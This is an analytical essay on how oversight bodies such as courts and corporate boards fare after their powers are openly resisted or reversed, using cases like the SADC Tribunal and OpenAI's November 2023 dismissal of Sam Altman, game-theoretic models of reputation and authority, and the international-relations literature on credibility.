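# What happens to an oversight power after its first contested use

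## Oversight powers, contested uses and reversals

An oversight power is a recognised ability to stop, reverse or formally object to another party's actions, or to dismiss that party. Courts hold such powers over governments, boards of directors over chief executives, and safety committees over the release of new products. This section covers what happens to such a power after its holder uses it against open resistance, especially when someone later reverses that use.

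Seven years after its first major case, the Tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of fifteen states, lost its power to hear complaints from private people against member governments. Michael Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer whose land the government meant to seize, brought that case in 2007. In November 2008 the judges found that Zimbabwe had denied Campbell and 77 other farmers access to justice, discriminated against them by race and failed to compensate them fairly. President Robert Mugabe told his supporters that "no one will follow that". Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016), in *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, recount what came next. The judges twice reported Zimbabwe's defiance to the summit of heads of state, the bloc's highest body. In August 2010 the summit ordered a review of the Tribunal and did not decide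 whether to renew five judges whose terms were running out, which left four, too few to accept new cases. A new protocol in 2014 took away the right of private people to sue.

Here, the Tribunal was the overseer and Zimbabwe's government was the overseen party. The Campbell judgment was a contested use, meaning one that the overseen party or its allies openly resist. The summit's response was a reversal, meaning that it undid the use, in this case by disabling the overseer. The summit never cancelled the judgment itself, though, and Campbell's lawyers took it to the South African courts. Zimbabwe eventually paid about $20,000 to keep property it owned there.

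### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is what the rules allow an overseer to decide. Effective authority is what the overseer can decide and have obeyed in practice. In economics, Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) drew a closely related distinction between the right to decide and "real" authority, the effective control over decisions. It gives the example of a company whose shareholders have little control over the board, whose board may be under the sway of the top executives, and whose executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions send them.

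Their model traces the gap to who knows what. A superior and a subordinate must pick one project out of several that look alike at first. The superior studies them and learns their worth with probability E; the subordinate learns it with probability e. A superior who knows the facts picks her own favourite. One who does not know them does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, since choosing blind could land her with something worse. Her expected payoff is

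E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the profit from her favourite project, α (a number above 0 and up to 1) is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is what the studying costs her. Suppose that a board learns the facts in a fifth of cases and its managers learn them in nine tenths. The board then decides 20% of the time and the managers 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and in the other 8% nobody knows enough to propose anything. The board's right to overrule is the same throughout.

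Subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before intervening. When the two sides want nearly the same thing, superiors have less to gain from intervening. So a board that never overrules its managers may be badly informed, or it may just agree with them.

In this model, the organisation does what the superior decides, an advantage that many overseers lack. The SADC judges had the evidence and ruled on it, but Zimbabwe ignored them. Effective authority therefore depends on obedience as well as information.

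An oversight power also depends on who sits above the overseer. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. Subordinates can decide only because the boss has promised not to overrule them, and that promise holds only as long as the boss has reason to keep it. The SADC judges' authority rested on a treaty, but the heads of state controlled both the treaty and the appointments. A national constitutional court has no such boss but faces a similar problem. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, points out that only the state itself has the power to enforce constitutional law against the state.

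An overseer's power can also lapse, meaning that it still exists on paper but nobody expects the overseer to use it. No vote or document marks when this happens.

### Four kinds of power

An oversight body can dismiss the person in charge, as OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023. Dismissal works only if the organisation will carry on under somebody else, so people with no formal say in the decision, such as employees who can threaten to quit, have leverage over it.

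A veto or halt stops an act and leaves things as they were. OpenAI says its Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, has the authority to delay a model's release until safety concerns are addressed. A company can defy a halt on a public release only by releasing the product, which everyone can see. An order to do something is easier to disobey quietly.

A binding ruling settles a particular dispute, and the stakes vary enormously. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, overturned the company's choice to leave a deepfake of a local politician on Facebook. Taking down one video is a small concession for Meta, whereas obeying the Campbell judgment would have required Mugabe to give up his signature policy. Both rulings were binding on paper, but a record of obedience in cases like the video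 predicts little about cases like Campbell.

Advisory bodies have the weakest oversight power, since formally they can only give advice, which the recipient may refuse. Their members can also threaten to resign and explain why in public. Each member can carry out that threat only once, and afterwards is no longer there to object to the next decision. The overseen party may also get to choose the successor or leave the seat empty.

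### Four kinds of reversal

The mildest reversal cancels the decision and leaves the overseer alone. Versteeg insists that this is different from an attack on the institution. Canada's parliament can override its Supreme Court, and American states frequently amend their constitutions to undo their supreme courts' decisions, yet observers widely regard such courts as independent. A legal way to override a decision may even protect a court, because an angry majority can get its way without acting against the judges. This protective effect is an inference, and it would not hold where the majority also wants to prevent the next ruling.

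The other three kinds, which are meant to affect the next ruling, are replacing the overseer's members, rewriting its powers, and abolishing it or depriving it of funds. This division helps in comparing overseers of many types. For courts alone, *How Courts Die* (Sobreira 2026) sorts attacks into those on membership and those on powers, and counts funding cuts among the latter. It also reports a scheme by Stephan Haggard and Lydia Tiede that counts funding separately. Hungary's government combined the first two kinds after 2010, when it enlarged the Constitutional Court, filled the new seats and removed many fiscal matters from the court's jurisdiction. In North Carolina, legislators halved the chief justice's administrative budget while the state was running a surplus. Boris Yeltsin shut Russia's Constitutional Court during the crisis of 1993.

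Members of an oversight body can be replaced without being removed, as the SADC case shows. Changing the Tribunal's jurisdiction required the consent of all member states, which should have protected it. But reappointing judges also required every state's consent, so Mugabe could empty the bench by refusing to agree. The protocol of the corresponding court in West Africa prevents this by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive.

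People can disagree about whether a change is a reversal at all. Arizona enlarged its supreme court from five judges to seven in 2016, and Georgia enlarged its court from seven to nine. Supporters in both states cited growing caseloads, while opponents called it court-packing. Sobreira argues that compliance with legal form cannot settle such questions and that the context has to be considered. Versteeg offers a more usable test, which treats a change as suspect when it reduces a court's ability to rule against the majority and follows rulings that the majority disliked. Even then, the timing is only evidence of motive.

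### When a halt ends as planned

Some uses of an oversight power end without anyone reversing them. If a safety committee delays a model until engineers fix a named fault, and they fix it, the power has worked as designed. The release that follows should not count as a reversal, because by that standard every temporary halt would end in one.

A halt that has run its course and a reversal are easy to confuse from outside, because in both cases a stopped activity starts again. They can be told apart by the restart rule, which sets the condition for ending the pause and who decides whether it has been met. A halt has run its course if the condition is the one announced at the start and the agreed judge has found it satisfied. The restart is a reversal, however it is publicly described, if the overseen party declares the condition met over the overseer's objection, or if pressure leads somebody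 to rewrite the condition halfway through. Many real cases will fall between the two because the condition is so vague ("until concerns are addressed") that each side can read it in its own favor. Pause commitments, in which AI companies promise to stop training or releasing models if stated conditions are met, have the same problem.

### What "stronger" and "weaker" mean afterwards

Versteeg advises judging a court's independence over time within one system rather than comparing courts across countries. The same advice applies to other overseers. A before-and-after comparison needs at least five measures, because the measures can move in different directions.

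Five things can change after a contested use. The first is the overseer's readiness to act again. The fair way to judge this is to compare its responses to similar provocations, since a raw count of later uses may fall because a more careful executive gives it less to object to. The second is obedience to later decisions, especially those that are hard to comply with. The third is legal scope, meaning what the rules still allow the overseer to decide, which is the easiest to check because it is written down. The fourth is the members' independence, which depends on who appoints them, who can remove them and what they stand to lose. The fifth is how much whoever attempts the next override stands to lose. Versteeg describes one source of this risk as a reservoir of public goodwill, which a court builds slowly and can lose fast. A government that attacks a well-regarded court risks its own popularity.

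Kenya's clash with the East African Court of Justice shows how far the measures can diverge. The court had blocked the swearing-in of Kenya's members of a regional legislature because of how Kenya had chosen them. Kenya asked its neighbours to abolish the court or remove its Kenyan judges. They refused but agreed to amend the treaty. The court's legal scope narrowed because complainants now had only two months to file, and its new appeals chamber read that limit strictly enough to defeat several credible human rights suits. The court also became less independent, because there were new rules for removing judges and the governments appointed more conservative judges to the appeals chamber.

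Kenya still obeyed the court. When the court confirmed its order in March 2007, Kenya lobbied Uganda and Tanzania for support, got none, and held fresh elections in May. The judges also remained assertive. Later that year they agreed to hear human rights complaints, although the treaty left that jurisdiction to a protocol that the states had not yet adopted. It is less clear whether the episode made another override harder. In 2008 the court held that the states had broken the treaty by shutting the public out of the amendment process, but it let the amendments stand. A government planning another attack could have concluded that abolition fails but hurried amendments survive. These results are too mixed to call the court simply "weaker" or "stronger" afterward.

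### Why cause is hard to establish

If an overseer acts, loses, and is weak for years afterwards, there are good reasons to hesitate before blaming the defeat, even though it is the obvious explanation.

Contested uses are an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Alter and colleagues note that rationalist theories expect judges to foresee political retaliation and avoid it. If overseers generally behave that way, clashes will occur only when the overseer has misjudged its position, cares too much about the issue to back down, or expects help. Aghion and Tirole's account suggests something similar, since a superior may cultivate a reputation for intervening only in important matters. A power's first serious use is then likely to concern the question on which the overseen party is least willing to yield. The Tribunal's first major case was about the central policy of a ruler who was already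 flouting a power-sharing deal that SADC had brokered. Perhaps a court that had begun with customs disputes would have survived to hear Campbell's case ten years later, but this can't be tested.

According to Alter and colleagues, most supposed backlashes against international courts amount to little more than angry speeches, and the vast majority of changes to the courts' founding treaties have widened their jurisdiction. Anyone who studies only the dramatic reversals will therefore overestimate how dangerous it is to use an oversight power.

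The reversal and the weakness that follows may also share a cause. Researchers writing for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict and cooperation, examined 98 countries over 31 years and found that attacks on courts often come after other checks on the executive have failed. A government with enough power to close a court can also ignore it after it reopens. Russia's Constitutional Court reopened under the 1993 constitution less able to restrain the president. The closure may have made the judges more cautious, but Yeltsin had also just won a constitutional crisis, and a court that had never been defeated might have fared no better against him.

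The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Alter and colleagues' study of three African courts, which drew on more than fifty interviews. All three courts were young, allowed private people to sue governments, and angered a member state within a few years of starting work. Gambia tried to restrict the West African court in 2009, after rulings in favour of detained journalists, and failed outright. Kenya got part of what it wanted and Zimbabwe nearly everything. Alter and colleagues find that state power, institutional design and the subject of the disputes do not sufficiently explain the difference. They attribute it to how well officials of the regional bodies, lawyers' associations and parliaments could mobilise in the courts' defence. With only three cases, this explanation is plausible but hardly proven, especially since the Zimbabwean dispute was unusually hard to rally support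 for, with white landowners suing a hero of the struggle against white minority rule. The study is also more useful for explaining why some reversals succeed than for showing what a successful reversal does to an overseer that survives it.

Some effects of an oversight power leave no public record. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, told Fortune (2025) that the committee can request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are in place. He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has stopped several releases or never tried to stop one. If managers had dropped a risky plan because they expected the committee to object, there might be nothing to record even in the confidential minutes. Almost every history of oversight leaves out successes of this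 kind, which makes oversight powers look weaker than they are. Unrecorded lapses are missing too, which makes the powers look stronger.

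## How one reversal changes what each side expects

A reversal gives the overseer evidence about its chances of prevailing next time and shows the overseen party the consequences of an override. In a small model of the two decisions, these lessons can have opposite effects, so the same fight may leave the oversight power stronger or weaker. The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real board or court.

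### When an overseer acts

Suppose that an overseer gains B if its decision stands and loses C if somebody reverses it. B could be the value of the harm it prevents, and C could be its members' seats, its budget or its good name. If p is the chance that the decision will stand, acting brings p·B − (1 − p)·C on average, while staying quiet brings nothing. Acting is the better choice when

p > C/(B + C)

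With B = 10 and C = 8, the threshold is 8/18, or about 0.44. An overseer that puts its chances at 0.6 will act.

How much one defeat changes that 0.6 depends on how much evidence supports that estimate. The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe an uncertain probability, using two numbers that work like running tallies of successes and failures. The best estimate of the probability is the success tally divided by the sum of both tallies, and each new result adds one to the matching tally.

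An overseer with a long record can be written as Beta(6,4), as if it had won six contested decisions and lost four. It then estimates its chance of winning the next one at 0.60. One reversal changes the tallies to 6 and 5 and lowers the estimate to 0.55, still comfortably above the threshold. A second reversal in a row lowers it to 0.50, and a third to 0.46. The overseer stops using its power only after the fourth, when the estimate falls to 0.43.

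A new overseer may also put its chances at 0.6, but on little more than a hunch, written Beta(0.6, 0.4). The two tallies add up to only one case's worth of evidence, which gives the hunch very little weight. A single reversal changes them to 0.6 and 1.4, and the estimate drops to 0.30. The drop is steep because Beta(0.6, 0.4) puts much of its weight near the two extremes. The overseer suspects that the executive will obey either nearly always or nearly never, but doesn't yet know which, so one act of defiance is strong evidence for "nearly never".

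A reversal can also raise C. If members have just watched their colleagues lose their seats, they may rate the harm from another defeat at 15 instead of 8, which moves the threshold to 15/25, or 0.60. The experienced overseer, at 0.55, then stops using its power after one reversal, although its record is still good. Cancelling a decision mainly lowers p, whereas dismissing members or cutting funds both lowers p and raises C.

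### Why silence can last

At an estimate of 0.30, the new overseer stops acting, so it gets no new results and its tallies stay at 0.6 and 1.4 indefinitely. A single success would raise the estimate to 1.6/3, or 0.53, which is enough for the overseer to act again, but it never makes the attempt. The estimate may be too low, either because the first case was unlucky or because a new chief executive would obey. The overseer can't learn this from its own experience, so the power lapses even though nobody decided to end it.

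One way out of this trap is to treat the next use partly as an experiment. Acting with a 0.30 chance of success loses 2.6 on average (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8). But a success would make each later use worth 1.6 on average, so an overseer that expects six more disputes can expect to gain 0.3 × 6 × 1.6, or about 2.9, which exceeds the loss. Members whose terms end next year can't expect those later gains. If the model is roughly right, short terms make silence after a defeat more likely to last.

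Old defeats may also eventually stop counting. If the reversal carries full weight in the first year and loses a tenth of that weight each year after, the new overseer is back above the threshold in the eighth year (0.6/1.3 = 0.46). It might also learn from the successes of similar bodies elsewhere. Both routes are slow, and in the meantime the overseen party draws its own conclusions from the overseer's inaction.

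### What the overseen party learns

An executive gains G by going ahead with something that the overseer would oppose. Let r be the chance that the overseer acts again, and K what the fight would cost the executive in resignations, lawsuits, lost time and bad press. Assume that the executive would win. It still holds back if

r × K > G

With G = 3, r = 0.8 and K = 2, the expected cost is 1.6, so the executive goes ahead. Suppose the fight is much more painful than it expected, and it learns that K is really 5. If the overseer is as willing to act as before, the expected cost of a second fight is 4.0, so the executive holds back, and the check is stronger even though the executive won. If the defeat has cut the overseer's willingness to 0.3, the expected cost is only 1.5, slightly less than before the first fight, and the executive goes ahead.

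So an override that badly damages the executive strengthens a check only if the overseer stays willing to act, which in this example means r has to stay above 0.6. After an override that does little damage, the overseer's willingness is not enough, because an executive that learns K is 1 will go ahead even when it is certain that the overseer will object. Zimbabwe's defiance of the Campbell judgment, which did it little damage, seems to be an example.

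Neither side knows how much the other stands to lose from a fight. An executive that suffered badly has good reason to pretend it was barely hurt, because an overseer that knew the truth would expect better treatment next time. An overseer that is afraid of another fight has a similar reason to look eager for one. Each has to judge the other by its conduct, a problem economists have studied for more than forty years.

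### Reputation in economic models

The reasoning comes from work on monopolists that start ruinous price wars to keep competitors out. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) describes a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one market after another. If a competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist gets *a*, which is more than 1. If it enters and the monopolist gives way, the entrant gets *b*, a number between 0 and 1, and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist fights, the entrant gets *b* − 1, which is a loss, and the monopolist gets −1.

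The game theorist Reinhard Selten had shown that if everyone knows all the payoffs, the monopolist won't fight early on to scare off later entrants, although one might expect it to. In the last market there is nobody left to scare, so the monopolist gives way, and the entrant knows it will. Fighting in the second-last market therefore wouldn't deter the last entrant, so the monopolist gives way there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

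Kreps and Wilson add the assumption that entrants see a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. A monopolist that doesn't can now profit by acting as if it did. With n markets left, an entrant stays out if it puts the chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting above b to the power n. Suppose b is one half and entrants put the chance at one in ten. That is above the threshold with four markets left (1/16) but below it with three (1/8), so they stay out until only three markets remain. A chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep them out if more than ten remain.

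In oversight, the overseer takes the monopolist's place and an executive weighing a risky step takes the entrant's. Two features of the model carry over directly. First, when no entrant comes in, nobody learns anything about the monopolist, just as an overseer that doesn't act learns nothing about its chances. Second, a single surrender destroys the monopolist's reputation. Entrants take it as proof of weakness, and every later one comes in, even if the monopolist fights again. Kreps and Wilson admit that they chose some of these beliefs for convenience. They also concede that they built the model to make reputation fragile, and add that this fragility is part of what makes reputation powerful.

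This is harsher than the tallies, where one bad result only lowers an estimate, because the two models describe different things. The monopolist has a reputation for being willing to fight, and a refusal to fight disproves it. The overseer's p is its chance of winning. A board that dismisses a chief executive and sees the decision undone has lost, but it has shown that it was willing to fight. If it gives in, it does so later, by letting the next provocation pass.

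Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach similar results in a different way. They define a reputation as the beliefs that others hold about a player's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. Their monopolist loses money on every price war, and everyone is nearly sure of that, but entrants see a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing the market. Fighting is still profitable overall because it deters later entrants. The monopolist doesn't have to drive out its current competitor, as long as the competitor usually ends up worse off than if it had gone elsewhere. Similarly, an overseer that loses a fight may still benefit from it if the executive ends up wishing it had picked another plan.

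Two more of their findings bear on oversight. A reputation is worth more to a firm, and the firm will pay more for it, when there are more future occasions to use it and when the firm cares more about the future. The same logic makes a long-serving overseer more willing to try again after a defeat. And as the entrants' doubt shrinks towards zero, price wars become extremely rare, but the fear of them still keeps some entrants away, so an effective reputation can leave almost no record of its use.

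Executives have reputations to protect as well. In the second half of their paper, Kreps and Wilson let the monopolist face one opponent repeatedly, with each side unsure whether the other is truly tough. This becomes a game of chicken. Fighting another round hurts both sides, but whichever side gives in loses the benefits of winning for the rest of the game, so both may keep fighting at a loss. In a version where time runs continuously, the monopolist is just willing to hold out if its opponent gives in at a rate of 1/(a·t), where t is the time left, a is what the monopolist gains per unit of time once its opponent gives in, and it loses 1 per unit of time while fighting. The more time is left, the smaller the chance of winning that justifies fighting on. With a = 2, the required rate is 5% a year when ten years remain and 50% a year when one remains.

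On this account, the first clash between a board and a founder who both expect to stay for a decade should be unusually hard. But a weak entrant that will play only once nearly always backs off, since it has no reputation to gain from a fight. An overseer may therefore have an easier time with a series of short-serving executives than with one who stays.

### Supporters who wait for each other

None of these models explains where p comes from. A court has no army and a board can't run the company by itself, so whether a decision stands depends largely on whether others back it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights against political officials as a coordination problem among citizens. Limits on power last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials respect them out of self-interest. They will do so if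 enough citizens would react together to a breach.

A simple example shows how one defeat can stop supporters from defending an overseer. Suppose there are two groups of supporters, and the defence works only if both turn out. Each group loses 1 by turning out and gains 3 if the defence succeeds. If a group thinks the other will turn out with probability q, its expected net gain from turning out is 3q − 1, so it should turn out only if q is above one third. Before the first contested use, each group might put q at one half and plan to turn out. Suppose something then goes wrong, one group stays at home, and the overseer loses. Each group might now put q at one quarter. Both would still like to save the overseer, but neither will turn out next time, because each thinks the other probably won't.

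A reversal can thus lower p without changing the rules or any supporter's opinion of the overseer, just by showing each supporter that the others did not come. The whole defence can collapse abruptly, because a small drop in q is enough if it takes q below one-third. This should also be easier to repair than a change in the rules, since one well-attended protest could raise q again, though supporters would still have to expect enough others to attend.

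Weingast adds that citizens are in unequal positions, which makes it hard for them to coordinate without an organiser. A breach usually hurts one group more than another, and the group that is spared may prefer not to get involved. That may be one reason it was so hard to rally support for the SADC Tribunal.

The account also changes the advice for a defeated overseer. If p reflects a fixed balance of power, acting again will probably fail. But if it reflects what supporters expect of each other, the overseer can improve its odds first, for instance by announcing what it would treat as a breach, so that they can all recognise when to act.

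### Do states that back down lose credibility?

Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether past conduct shapes expectations in this way. Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling thought that a state which gave in once would invite challenges everywhere, and this belief helped to draw the United States into Vietnam. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, Yuji Maeda's 2024 overview for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, traces how scholars turned against this view in the 1990s and then partly returned to it.

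Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) based its criticism on psychology. People tend to attribute conduct they dislike to the other person's character, but conduct they welcome to circumstances. When a state backs down, its adversary is pleased and concludes that the situation forced the retreat, so it doesn't come to see the state as weak. The state's allies are dismayed and do conclude that it is weak. If the state stands firm, its allies attribute that to circumstances and give it no credit. As NIDS recounts, Dale Copeland objected that long-standing allies may see each other as members of one team, and the bias could then work in the state's favour.

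If Mercer's argument also applies to oversight, an executive would not think less of an overseer that let something pass, but the overseer's own supporters would. On Weingast's account, the supporters' expectations matter most.

Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) argued, without relying on psychology, that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time. His 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, had already used archives to study how American and British officials judged Soviet threats in the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, yet its credibility in Washington and London grew. The same officials worried constantly about their own reputation. Press's *The Credibility of Power* (2004) found much the same in 1930s Germany, where leaders believed British and French threats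 while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted, whatever Britain and France had done before.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, tested the question statistically on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to open fighting. For each pair of states, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other in each year. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force. That reputation counted fully in the following year and lost a tenth of its value each year after that. They assumed this decline, and also tried other rates.

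States that had yielded in the previous year were more than two and a half times as likely to be challenged as states that had not yielded for ten years. Some of that gap arose because certain states get into more disputes of every kind. After allowing for this and for military strength, distance, alliances and type of government, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found that the risk more than doubled. Standing firm also helped, as a state without a military victory in the past ten years was 50% more likely to be challenged than one that had won the year before.

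Yielding also raised the risk of a challenge from states other than the original opponent by about 60%, a smaller increase than for the opponent itself. The effect depended on the subject of the dispute. A state that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had a much smaller and possibly chance effect on territorial disputes. For an overseer, this suggests that giving way on a product launch would lead to more contested launches but have less effect on disputes over other subjects, such as executive pay.

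Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that the archives and the statistics disagreed because Press looked in the wrong place. During a crisis, leaders discuss fresh news such as troop movements, because they have already absorbed the lessons of earlier disputes. A leader who has watched a rival retreat may also conclude that the rival doesn't care much about the issue, and Press would count that as a judgement about interests, even though it came from the rival's past behaviour. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo give the example of Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, inferred from Britain's conduct since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia, that it would not fight for a colonial possession. He reached that conclusion before the invasion, so a historian who read only the papers from the crisis itself would miss it.

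The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't refute Press. Weakness that the control variables don't capture could cause states both to yield and to face later challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found the effect after accounting for lasting differences between pairs of states, but that check could miss a recent decline in strength. The same ambiguity affects oversight. An executive that disregards a defeated board may have learned from the defeat, or it may just see that the board no longer has the votes.

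Others, including Pfundstein Chamberlain in *The Credibility Myth Revisited*, doubt that the study measures reputation at all. The study's data do record what states did, not what anybody thought of them. In a longer reply for War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, Pfundstein Chamberlain points to Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He considered America's past conduct, believed that it would attack, and resisted anyway. In the terms used above, r was close to 1, but yielding was still worse for him than fighting, and a reputation for acting doesn't deter somebody in that position.

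Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (War on the Rocks, 2016) cite a parallel within states, where governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. Opinion has since moved towards their view. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) see the newer books as a step towards consensus that reputation matters, but find that the field still cannot fully explain how observers draw their conclusions. Yarhi-Milo has argued one side of this debate, but Maeda's overview describes the prevailing view in similar terms.

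The contrast between the new overseer and the experienced one also has a counterpart in this literature. Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) combined survey experiments with a study of how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev judged presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. Its main result, as summarised by Debs, Blankenship and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 14-12*, is that a leader's early words and deeds strongly affect a reputation that later becomes hard to change. Lupton also found that people judge a new leader largely on that leader's own conduct. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, by contrast, found that a state that had yielded was as exposed after a change of leader as before it. It is therefore unclear whether the replacements on a purged board will be judged on their own conduct or on their predecessors' defeat.

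The greatest difficulty in applying any of this to a reversal is that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo deliberately left out states that fought and lost, and a reversed overseer belongs in that group. Such a state may look weak, or it may look formidable for having fought at all, as Egypt did after the 1973 war, which it lost militarily but gained from politically. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo do mention a study by Grieco that covers these states. It found that states that had failed to use force in past crises were more likely to be challenged again by the same opponent, while states that had been defeated were less likely to be. Defeated states may have had little left worth challenging them over, but the pattern is what one would expect if the winners had also suffered in the fight and thought the losers might fight again.

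## How staff and investors can reverse a board's decision: OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the next Tuesday the directors had agreed to take him back, and most of them had agreed to leave. Nearly all the staff had threatened to quit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them. No court, regulator or owner had overruled the board.

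Early press accounts relied on unnamed insiders. Better evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left years before, took OpenAI to trial over its change from a charity into a profit-making business. Several people who had taken part in the dismissal testified under oath, mostly in depositions recorded in 2025. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The trial therefore did not settle who had been right in 2023.

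### The board's legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control of both. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* includes a trial exhibit from 2018, a term sheet for investors in the planned subsidiary. It warned that the directors would owe their duties only to the nonprofit, and that investors would be wise to think of their money as a kind of donation.

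Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that OpenAI's investors could not do this. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who works at a Georgetown University research centre. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote against themselves, so a majority required all four other directors. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it unfeasible until several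 directors left and Altman's friends no longer made up most of the board.

### What the directors knew

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time of the launch, recalled that the entire board had objected to the lack of notice. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree about the lack of notice.

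Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published longer extracts from the depositions. McCauley confirmed six matters that had counted against Altman:

- He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He dragged his feet over adding an expert on AI safety to the board.
- He told the directors that a safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
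- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a safety review.
- He said that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, from such a review.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.

Toner also said that Altman owned OpenAI's startup investment fund and had not told the board, although he counted as a director without a financial interest in the company. In April 2023, she said, he proposed that D'Angelo step down because of a conflict of interest. The board had recently agreed what would count as an unacceptable conflict, and by her account D'Angelo's did not qualify. She came to think that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively. If she was right, the two sides were already fighting over who would sit on the board seven months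 before the dismissal.

In the autumn Sutskever sent the three outsiders a 52-page memo that accused Altman of persistent lying and of setting his executives against each other. He did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, and that he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

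Some of the evidence is weaker than the number of witnesses suggests. Murati, McCauley and Sutskever all testified about GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever relied on Murati, and McCauley cited screenshots that probably came from her too, so the three accounts amount to little more than Murati's. Her account is at least first-hand. In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters reported her sworn statement that Altman had misstated the legal department's view. The complaint about ChatGPT's launch is better supported, because each director knew from her own experience that nobody had told her.

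Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always seemed honest with him.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). OpenAI (2023) announced the change on Friday. The directors said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered their work, but gave no examples. They said they expected a seamless transition. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received one minute's notice.

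The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures by that evening, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Over the weekend, hundreds of employees posted messages of support for Altman. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that she and her colleagues had heard Altman and Brockman were calling staff and telling them there had been "an evil coup". At a meeting with the directors, executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

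Sutskever and Toner also disagree about a call the board held that weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, though both accept that it took place. Sutskever testified that the call was about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy with the idea and remembered the other directors as much more favourable, Toner most of all. Toner publicly denied this when the deposition came out. Marketing AI Institute quotes her as writing that she had not arranged the call and did not remember the others supporting a merger. Practical obstacles soon ended the talks.

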